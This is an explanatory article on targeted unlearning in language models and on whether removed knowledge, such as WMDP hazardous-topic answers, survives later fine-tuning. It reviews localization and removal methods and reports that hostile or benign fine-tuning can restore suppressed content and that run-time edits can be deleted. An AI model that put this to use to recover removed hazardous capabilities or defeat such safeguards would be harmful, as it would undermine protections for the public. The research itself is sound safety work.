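# How long targeted unlearning lasts when a model keeps being trained

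## What is targeted unlearning, and why might later training undo it?

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It started as a privacy technique. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a model that has memorised it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes newer uses, including removing knowledge of chemical weapons or cyberattacks and correcting unwanted behaviour.

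Targeted (or localized) unlearning changes only the internal parts of the model that seem to carry the unwanted content, in the hope that a small change does less damage to everything else. But researchers find those parts in one version of the model, and models usually change after that. Developers update them, customers adapt them, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the model.

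### The parts of a language model

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple processing nodes called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Activations are the numbers that flow through the network while it handles a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed. The unlearning discussed here alters the weights, though researchers often look for the targeted content in the activations.

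Most leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between words and consists of several attention heads. Heads can specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes an early analysis in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners. The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each word position separately, and much research associates it with stored facts. *NEAT* (2025) writes the layer as a sum, in which both blocks add their output to a running list of numbers for each word. Because the outputs are added together, more than one part of the network can supply the same piece of information.

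A component is any part of the model that can be singled out, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a direction in activation space. Localization means deciding which components carry the target content. Typically, a procedure scores each component by its importance to that content and selects those that score above a threshold.

A model is trained in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives it general knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen dataset.

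### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning run starts from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, and the retain set holds content on which the model should stay as it was. Many methods turn the pair into a single objective with two terms,

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where training lowers the total and the number α sets how much weight preservation gets against removal. Push hard on the forget term alone and the model may lose its general abilities along with the unwanted ones.

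The standard test for hazardous content is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while later papers use 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to the dangerous material or leads up to it, because publishing the dangerous material would itself be a hazard. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

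Li and colleagues also introduced a removal method, now usually called RMU, which lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. That is a good result by the usual aims, but these scores were measured right after the removal, before any further training.

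### A timeline, and three ways to fail

Localization happens at time 0. Removal starts from the weights at that point and ends at time 1. Time 2 is when the model is tested again, after any later updates. Training can change which components carry particular content or how they represent it. This change, called drift, can matter both during removal and between time 1 and time 2.

The usual procedure chooses which components to train at time 0 and does not revise that choice. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this locate-then-update. The procedure finds the critical components in the current weights, freezes all the others, and trains. Freezing limits drift during the removal because frozen weights cannot change, but it does not prevent drift entirely. What a component contributes also depends on the signals it receives, some of which come from components that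 are changing. After time 1 the freeze usually ends, since a customer who fine-tunes the model has no reason to update only the few MLP layers that someone else selected for unlearning.

Removed content can return for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The edit may have targeted the wrong part of the model from the start. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the components that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the later ones that read the fact and format it as an answer. They suspect that searching for the components that most affect the output will tend to find the later ones. Editing those would suppress the answer but leave the fact in the model, where other routes could still reach it. If so, the solution is better localization, and tracking the target over time would not help.

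A location that was correct before training can also become wrong as training continues. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose critical components are B1 and B2 before training and would become A1 and A2 if every weight were free to change. Someone who localizes before training freezes A1 and A2, the components that training would have made critical. Their experiments train models to perform tasks, so applying the example to unlearning is an inference. If the content moved in the same way, a removal procedure that kept changing B1 and B2 would be changing components that no longer held it. The remedy is to localize again as the weights change, or to predict where the content will move.

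The removal may also succeed, and later training may then rebuild the content in other components. Barez and colleagues warn that a model made to unlearn a specific chemical synthesis may reconstruct it by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. Finding the old components again would not help in this case, because they no longer hold the content. A removal method that makes rebuilding slow might help, as might training that confines the content to one place from the start.

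The three cases look alike from outside because in each one the model fails the question at time 1 and answers it at time 2. Telling them apart requires measurements inside the network at all three times. If the content was already present outside the chosen components at time 0, that points to a bad location. If it was inside them at time 0 and outside them at time 1, it moved. Rebuilding is the natural explanation only if the content was absent from the whole network at time 1, which is hard to establish. A method can also target exactly the right components but only suppress the content there, so that a small change to the model brings it back in the same place.

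The updates between time 1 and time 2 vary a good deal:

- Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with suitable answers.
- Customer fine-tuning adapts it to one organisation's documents or tasks.
- Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.
- Continued pretraining feeds it more raw text, often to bring its knowledge up to date.
- Further removal requests start another unlearning run on a model that has already been through one.

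They differ in how far they move the weights and in what they contain. Fresh web text may well include the removed material, whereas a company's invoices will not. When content comes back after training on data that does not contain it, the later training cannot have taught it from scratch in any ordinary sense. Such training is benign fine-tuning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls the recovery that follows it benign relearning. Repeated removal requests have had less study, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, lists them among the open problems.

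### How to measure whether removal lasts

The simplest measure is forget accuracy, the share of questions about the removed content that the model still answers correctly. It should be compared with the score from blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. Zephyr's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, or from about 40 points above chance to about 4. A score far below 25% would be no better, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

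To measure durability, researchers test the model again after further training. One way is to fix the amount of training and measure how much accuracy returns. Yoon and colleagues found two problems in an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which compared fine-tuning datasets after one pass through each. The datasets differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more updates. Recovery can also peak and then fall, so a single test may miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and reported the maximum recovery. Some of the apparent differences between datasets then largely disappeared.

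The other way is to count how much training the model needs to return to its old score. Researchers call this time to relearn, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related measure of how quickly a model relearns forgotten data. The count is useful for estimating how much training an attack would need, but it is weak evidence that the content has gone unless there is something to compare it with. If a model regains its score in 200 steps, the knowledge may have been there all along, or 200 steps may be what it takes to learn the material for the first time.

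One way to test whether the removal was complete is to compare the unlearned model with a model of the same design that was trained the same way but without the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving both models the same later training. If the removal was complete, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set should end up no higher than the other model's.

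They could compare against a model retrained without the forget set because they worked with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In one experiment, the forget set was untypical pictures of airplanes from a collection with ten classes. A model that had never seen those pictures still got about 50% of them right, because it had learned about airplanes from other pictures of them. A researcher who used chance, which is 10%, as the baseline would have wrongly counted the other 40 points as a leak. When training continued on the retain set alone, this reference model stayed at 50%, while models treated with many of the usual unlearning methods climbed close to 100%. Both had the same further training, so the gap must come from something the unlearning left behind.

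Retraining a large language model for this comparison is seldom affordable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Shankar and colleagues still define true forgetting as equivalence to the retrained model. They distinguish it from behavioural suppression, in which the model stops giving the answer, and from a weakening of the internal representation. None of the families of methods they review achieves true forgetting.

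Researchers can avoid this cost by using invented content. TOFU, a benchmark that Yoon and colleagues use, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on them and then try to remove what it learned about some of the authors. Fine-tuning another model without those authors is cheap. The test is less realistic, though, because knowledge learned in a brief fine-tuning run may be stored in the weights differently from knowledge learned during pretraining.

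### The relearning test of Deeb and Roger

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to avoid needing the retrained model for facts that a model learned in pretraining. They first distinguish removing information from hiding it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed that information, it would have produced the same weights, apart from the randomness of training, in a world where the founding year was 1949. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

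Researchers can estimate whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights or only blocked the model from using them. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. Then they divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. Learning when a treaty was signed cannot teach a model when a distant earthquake struck, so if the model can again answer questions about V, those facts were still in its weights, and training on T only undid whatever was blocking them.

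They used five groups of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The main model was Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing only one format. They summarize the results with the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tried. The ratio does not subtract chance accuracy, so if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one was only guessing, the recovery rate would still be 31%.

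The argument depends on T teaching nothing about V, which Deeb and Roger checked with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, six points above guessing and not far outside the test's margin of error. This is the never-trained reference model again, and here it takes only one fine-tuning run. When the researchers first taught the invented birthdays to the model by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three methods held up far better than they had on pretrained facts, so a benchmark built on freshly taught content can make a method look better than it is.

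A model's weights can still hold information that seems to be missing from its activations. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's activations, on their unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But when Deeb and Roger retrained a Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released, most of the lost accuracy returned. Guo and colleagues later used Deeb and Roger's design with different proportions, retraining an edited model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half.

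If training on T restores the facts in V, that is strong evidence that the content survived, but a failure to restore them is weaker evidence that it was removed. The facts might be hidden in separate parts of the network, so that training on T recovers nothing in V even though all of them are still there. The test also provides little evidence about what routine updates will do, since it trains on part of the removed content, which a routine update may never touch. It works only for content that can be divided into independent facts. The ability to write code can't be, and Deeb and Roger offer no way to split such a skill into a T and a V.

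## How are harmful components found and removed?

Localization methods differ in what they score (single weights, neurons, connections or directions) and in what they hold fixed while scoring. All the methods below measure the model at time 0, before the removal changes it.

### Gradient saliency

The simplest score for a weight is the gradient of a loss with respect to that weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Ordinary training already computes gradients, so scoring every weight takes little more computation than running the forget set through the model.

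Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, turned these gradients into a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and L for the forget loss, the entry for weight i is

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L/∂θᵢ| ≥ t at θ = θ₀, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The absolute value is there because a weight can matter in either direction. Fan and colleagues set the threshold t at the median, so about half of the weights pass. The removal then changes only those:

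θ = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δθ,

where Δθ is the change that training makes and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a model has five weights, with gradients of 0.02, −0.90, 0.40, −0.05 and 0.60. The median of the absolute values is 0.40, so the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). With a step size of 0.1, a removal step that raises the forget loss would change the weights by 0.002, −0.09, 0.04, −0.005 and 0.06. The mask keeps the changes of −0.09, 0.04 and 0.06 and sets the other two to zero. Every later step uses the same mask.

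For image classifiers, Fan and colleagues combined the mask with random labelling, in which the model trains on the forget pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels, plus a retain term. They tested this on a small classifier, using a random tenth of its training pictures as the forget set, and compared the result with a model retrained without those pictures. Averaged over four measures, the classifier differed from the retrained model by 7.15 percentage points with random labelling alone and by 1.15 with the mask added. In a separate test with a random mask, an image generator produced noise when asked for the forgotten class and worse images of some other classes. The choice of weights therefore mattered in the generator, at least right after the removal.

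SalUn scores the weights using gradients of the loss on the correct labels, but then trains them to minimise the loss on wrong labels together with the retain loss. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) object mainly that SalUn never updates its mask, and they propose one that changes during the removal.

### Weighing the forget set against the retain set

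SalUn builds its mask without using the retain set, so it may select a weight that harmless abilities also depend on. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) bases its score for each weight on how much the forget loss would change if that weight were scaled slightly up or down and the model then readjusted to minimize the retain loss again.

An exact answer would need the Hessian of the retain loss, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights that is about 49 quintillion entries. Jia and colleagues replace the whole table with a single number γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They also assume that the scaling is very small, which lets them drop the higher-order terms. The score is then proportional to

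Sᵢ = θᵢ fᵢ − (1/γ) rᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss at the starting weights. The first term is an existing score from network pruning and estimates the effect of shrinking the weight towards zero. The second corrects for the readjustment.

Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for two of their tasks, 10⁴ for a third and 10⁶ for a fourth, guided by how closely the retain set resembled the original training data. Because γ varies by twelve orders of magnitude between tasks, it is more a tuned hyperparameter than a measurement of curvature.

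On the WMDP questions, they applied the mask to Zephyr-7B together with negative preference optimization, a removal objective explained below. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 30.2%, compared with 33.2% when the same objective could change every weight. The mask made a much larger difference to MMLU, which fell from 58.2% to 50.3% with the mask and to 37.5% without it, so its main benefit was in preserving the model's general knowledge.

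A random-mask control on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, supports the same conclusion. With the same removal objective, WAGLE's mask scored 0.960 on an average of four forgetting measures, and a random mask scored 0.955. WAGLE's mask preserved other abilities better, scoring 0.619 against 0.423. With another objective, gradient difference, the gap in forgetting was somewhat wider, at 0.535 against 0.495. When a random selection removes nearly as much as a careful one, a high forgetting score is weak evidence that the selected weights held the content.

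### Scoring neurons

Neurons are larger units than weights and easier to connect with particular facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studies BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. It treats an MLP layer as a memory with keys and values. The first matrix determines how strongly each neuron fires on a given input, and each neuron then adds its stored value vector to the output, scaled by how strongly it fires.

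A plain gradient can mislead here, since a neuron may matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the output has levelled off at its current activation. Dai and colleagues therefore raise the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in small steps, add up the gradients along the way and multiply by a:

score = a × ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w at w = sa) ds,

where w is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. They use 20 steps to approximate the integral. They keep neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score, repeat this with several wordings of the same fact, and retain only the neurons that most of the wordings share. That last filter is meant to drop neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

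This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activity had almost no effect. A 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, so these neurons contribute to the fact but are not the only place it is stored.

Because private information is often longer than one word, *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the score to whole phone numbers, names and sentences by adding up contributions over all the word pieces. When there are many private texts, DEPN finds the neurons that score highest for the most texts and sets their activations to zero. Wu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on the Enron company's emails. They measured exposure, a logarithmic score for how high the true phone number ranks among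 all possible numbers. Editing 200 neurons lowered exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which means the true number dropped about sixtyfold in the ranking. It still ranked nearly 300 times higher than in a model that had never seen the emails, where exposure was 1.58.

These scores come from varying one neuron at a time while keeping every other neuron's incoming weights and stored values fixed. They also depend on the wording of the prompts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used reversed and reworded facts to test edits based on knowledge neurons and on a related method called ROME. The edits often failed to carry over, which suggests they had changed links between particular words more than knowledge of the fact.

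### Swapping activations between runs

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas a causal test makes a real change and measures what happens. Causal tracing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, takes three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stores all the activations.
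2. The corrupted run receives the same prompt with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single clean activation, at one layer and one word position.

The score of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the state in layer 15 at the last piece of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLP layers contributed much more than attention did.

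Meng and colleagues then tested the location by editing the weights there. Their method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix W so that the pattern for a subject, k, retrieves a new value. The new matrix, W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, disturbs other outputs as little as possible. C is estimated from ordinary text and describes which patterns commonly occur, and Λ supplies the correction. They conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a fact could also be stored in a middle layer other than the one where tracing finds it.

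Testing one activation at a time becomes expensive. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers usually apply causal tracing to whole layers' states because single neurons would take too much computing. Attribution patching gets round this with an estimate. If e is the activation passing along one connection, the effect of replacing its clean value with a corrupted one is roughly

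(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e,

where M is whatever measure of the output the researcher cares about. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, give this estimate for every connection at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, checked it against real swaps in a small model and found only weak agreement, with an R² of 0.27. Even so, on two of three tasks it recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand better than a slower method built on real swaps.

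That slower method is ACDC, introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit is a small subnetwork that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. ACDC represents the model as a graph of components and connections, starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it tests every incoming connection by replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt. If this increases the output distribution's divergence from the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier work had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which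 ACDC tests the connections.

Researchers have since moved towards learned masks and estimates that need less compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that these two approaches located circuits best. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the successful entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

To use a circuit for unlearning, a researcher has to separate the components used for the forget set from those used for the retain set. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for each set and translates both into logic. A component that works when either of two inputs is present acts as an OR gate, so both inputs must be disabled to stop it. A component that needs both inputs acts as an AND gate, so disabling one is enough. A solver then looks for an assignment that breaks the forget circuit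 and leaves the retain circuit intact. Components that only the forget circuit needs get one round of training on the forget loss alone. Those that both circuits need get five further rounds with both losses. *CURE* (2026) uses a similar split for language models that recommend products.

All of these tests compare activations inside one version of the model without changing its weights. The results depend on the chosen prompts and on what replaces the missing activation.

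### Directions and features

A model may represent a piece of content as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, rather than in single neurons. A common way to find this direction is to average the model's activations over texts that contain the content and subtract the average over texts that do not.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer many candidate directions at once. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector h as a short sum,

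h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is its strength on the current input. Most strengths are zero. A researcher looks for features that are active on the forget set and mostly silent elsewhere. The dictionary of directions stays fixed after the SAE's own training, and it describes the activations of the model version that produced them. If later training changes those activations, the old dictionary may fit them less well.

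### Removing what has been found

The crudest way to remove a component is to set it to zero. In their tests, Dai and colleagues set a neuron's activation to zero while the model ran, which left the stored weights unchanged. To erase whole relations, such as birthplace, they instead set the stored value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing birthplace roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on other relations. Erasing citizenship raised perplexity on that relation by only 37%.

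For a single neuron, the two operations have the same effect on the output, but they behave differently once training resumes. The gradient for a zeroed value vector depends on how strongly its neuron fires. The neuron still fires because its incoming weights are intact, so the first update can start to rebuild the vector. In a standard MLP layer without bias terms, if the incoming weights were also set to zero, neither they nor the value vector would receive a gradient, and the neuron would stay inactive.

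Projection removes a direction. For a unit vector v,

h' = h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h gives h' = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. This changes only the activations, but the same effect can be built into the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) shows that it is mathematically equivalent to replace W with W − vvᵀW for every matrix W that writes to the model's running list of numbers.

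Projection sets the activations' component along v to zero, on the assumption that zero is a neutral value. If that component is far from zero on ordinary text, the edited activations may be unlike any the later layers received in training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports a model that produced nonsense after such an edit.

Masked fine-tuning trains the selected weights on a removal objective and freezes the rest. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and pushes the probability p of each forget-set answer down. Its loss is log p, which has no lower limit, so the push continues after the model has stopped giving the answer and can wreck its other abilities. Adding normal training on the retain set gives gradient difference. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses

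loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for the same answer and β is a positive setting. This loss flattens out as p falls. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets about 2% of the push that gradient ascent would give it. Jia and colleagues found NPO the most aggressive of the three objectives they tried on TOFU, even so. A third option, preference optimization, trains the model towards a set reply such as "I don't know", which may leave the knowledge where it was.

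RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations at one layer. Li and colleagues choose a random direction u before training and minimise

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set, plus α‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set,

where h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the original and c sets the length of the target. Hazardous text thus produces a meaningless signal at that layer, and ordinary text produces the signal it always did. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Whatever later layers have stored about the topic is still in their weights, although they no longer receive a usable input.

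| Removal | What changes | Stored in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a neuron's activation to zero | Activations during each run | No |
| Setting its value vector to zero | Part of an MLP matrix | Yes |
| Projecting v out of the activations | Activations during each run | No |
| Projecting v out of the matrices | Every matrix that writes to the running list | Yes |
| Subtracting an SAE feature | Activations during each run | No |
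| Masked fine-tuning, including RMU | The selected weights or layers | Yes |

An edit applied only at run time depends on extra code, which anyone who holds the weights can delete. Later training cannot overwrite this code, but the model may learn to represent the same content in another direction. Edits stored in the weights are copied with the model, but any later update can change them. Mansi and colleagues report that run-time methods for image generators also slow generation severalfold and are sensitive to their settings.

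### Why a score from the start can become outdated

A fixed mask is safe if the components that rank highest at the starting weights still rank highest after thousands of updates. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues describe this as a basic and unverified assumption of the locate-then-update procedure. SalUn's formula shows what it would take for the assumption to hold. After training has changed the weights by Δθ, the gradient for weight i is approximately

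gᵢ(θ) ≈ gᵢ(θ₀) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δθⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the forget loss with respect to weights i and j. The mask uses the first term only. The second term grows as the selected weights move, and it can be large even for a frozen weight, because the sum runs over the changes in all the others.

In the five-weight example, the first weight had a gradient of 0.02 and the third had 0.40, so the mask froze the first and trained the third. Suppose that raising the forget loss changes the second weight by −0.3 and the third by 0.2, and that the second derivatives are all zero except H₁₂ = −2 and H₃₃ = −1.5. The first gradient becomes 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.62, and the third becomes 0.40 − 0.3 = 0.10. A mask computed now would select the first, second and fifth weights, but the old mask still trains the third and keeps the first frozen.

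The ranking still holds after small changes to the weights. If each gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance the weights move, weight i stays on the same side of the threshold t as long as K‖Δθ‖ is smaller than the gap between |gᵢ(θ₀)| and t. But in a model with billions of weights, many have gradients very close to a threshold set at the median, and SalUn does not limit how far the weights move.

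Redundancy can make the ranking miss a component even if the content never moves. Suppose two components supply the same fact with strengths of 2.0 and 1.9, and the output depends only on the stronger one. The weaker component's gradient is zero, so the mask freezes it. Once training pushes the stronger one below 1.9, the frozen component determines the answer. A swap test that disabled only the weaker component would also have missed it, because the output would not have changed.

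Other scores have the same gap. The integral for knowledge neurons covers a long path, but it varies only one neuron and holds the rest of the model fixed. Circuit discovery makes large changes to activations but doesn't change the weights. WAGLE lets the other weights readjust, but only for a tiny change and with a rough approximation of the curvature. Rankings may not shift much in practice, because the relevant second derivatives could be small. For SalUn, Mansi and colleagues report that the number of neurons passing the threshold in an image generator changed after every fine-tuning step.

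## Do the located components move as training continues?

The most direct way to test whether a task's circuit stays in the same place is to find it, train the model, and find it again. Chen and colleagues did this in *Navigating by Old Maps* with two open language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They fine-tuned the models for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and took twenty measurements per epoch. The tasks ranged from recalling facts to small skills such as reversing a list. In most runs, they trained the model on both a target task and a second task it was supposed to stay good at, usually OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

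The components in this study are whole weight matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention head, and two matrices from each MLP layer. Mistral-7B has roughly 4,000 of them. Only 64 belong to MLP layers, but each of those is much larger than the matrices of a single head.

Chen and colleagues introduced three measures. Circuit Distance compares the circuit at the starting weights θ₀ with the circuit at some later weights θ:

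CD = Σₑ |Iₑ(θ₀) − Iₑ(θ)|.

The sum runs over all connections e, and Iₑ is the causal effect of connection e, measured by swapping activations between prompts, as in ACDC. The result is scaled by the largest range of effects seen, so that tasks with bigger outputs don't automatically get bigger distances.

Circuit Stability compares two circuits from a single version of the model, each extracted using its own random fifth of the task's data. It computes the rank correlation between the two lists of effects. A value near 1 means the connections rank in nearly the same order in both lists. Chen and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the model does not yet have one consistent way of doing the task, though a noisy extraction method would also produce low values.

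Circuit Conflict compares two tasks by translating their circuits into logical clauses, as CLUE does, and using a solver to look for the smallest set of clauses that cannot all hold at once. A larger set means the two tasks have more incompatible requirements for the same components.

### How far the circuits moved

When training could update every weight, the circuits changed on every task. The distances below are for Mistral-7B, in units of 10⁻⁵. For the last three tasks, Chen and colleagues used only 500 examples, all of which the model already answered correctly, so it had nothing left to learn from them.

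| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reverse (reversing a list) | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Gender (choosing a pronoun), already correct | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| SST2 (judging sentiment), already correct | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Winogrande (resolving a reference), already correct | 1.06 | 0.82 |

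The circuits for the mastered tasks moved less than those for tasks the model did badly at, but they still moved, and accuracy on the mastered examples fell by 3 to 7 points. The circuits moved more when the model had more abilities to preserve. For Induction, the attention distance was 1.43 when the model trained on that task alone and 1.85 when it also had to preserve ten others.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention heads carry skills, which move easily, and that MLP layers store knowledge, which mostly stays in place. The table supports this only in part. The MLP distance for the two skills is nearly twice that for the two sets of facts, so skills moved more in both kinds of component. For Gender, the MLP distance is larger than the attention distance. Attention and MLP distances are also hard to compare, because each is a sum and the scaling Chen and colleagues describe does not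 divide by the number of connections. Thousands of attention matrices could produce a larger total than 64 MLP matrices even if each connection changed by the same amount. Comparing tasks within one column avoids this problem and shows a clear difference between facts and skills.

### Old locations against random ones

If circuits move during training, a location found beforehand should be a poor guide to which components to train. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B in three ways: updating all weights, only the 800 located components, or only 800 random components. The random set had the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices as the located set.

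On arithmetic, training only the located components worked better than training everything, but no better than training the random ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights, and it matters little which ones. Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison for unlearning on two targets, the biology questions from WMDP and the Induction skill. They measured forget efficacy, which is one minus the accuracy on the target.

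| Components trained | WMDP-Bio: forget efficacy | WMDP-Bio: OpenBookQA accuracy | Induction: forget efficacy | Induction: OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |

They argue that old locations still work for factual knowledge because its circuits move slowly, but fail for skills because those circuits have moved by the time the locations are needed. Because targeted unlearning and fact editing are usually tested on factual knowledge, they think the field has mistaken the slow movement of factual circuits for a success of localization, which they call an "illusion of effectiveness".

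The gaps are too small to support a contrast between knowledge and skills. Located components beat random ones by 2.0 points on WMDP-Bio and by 0.3 on Induction, so the contrast rests on a difference of 1.7 points. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives a forget efficacy of 0.75, which puts the three biology results 1.4, 3.4 and 6.5 points from complete forgetting and leaves little room for methods to differ. Induction has a similar problem, since both restricted runs are already above 0.95. If the test used all 1,273 biology questions, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2.0-point biology gap. Chen and colleagues report that results varied little across five random seeds, but they show a representative run and give no spread for this comparison.

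The distances from the same runs support their reading better. On WMDP-Bio, the MLP distance was 0.57 with all weights free, 0.74 with the located components and 0.96 with the random ones. The located set disturbed the biology circuit less than the random set did, which suggests that the old location still contained useful information. On Induction, the distance was slightly larger with the located components (1.11) than with the random ones (1.05).

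In both cases, freezing most of the model increased the measured movement. Frozen matrices can contribute to this movement because the signals around them still change. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the freeze excluded components that training would have made critical, as in their A1 and A2 example. Circuit Conflict doesn't explain the forgetting results, though. On WMDP-Bio, training all the weights gave the lowest conflict (1,055, against 1,091 for the located set) and the least forgetting.

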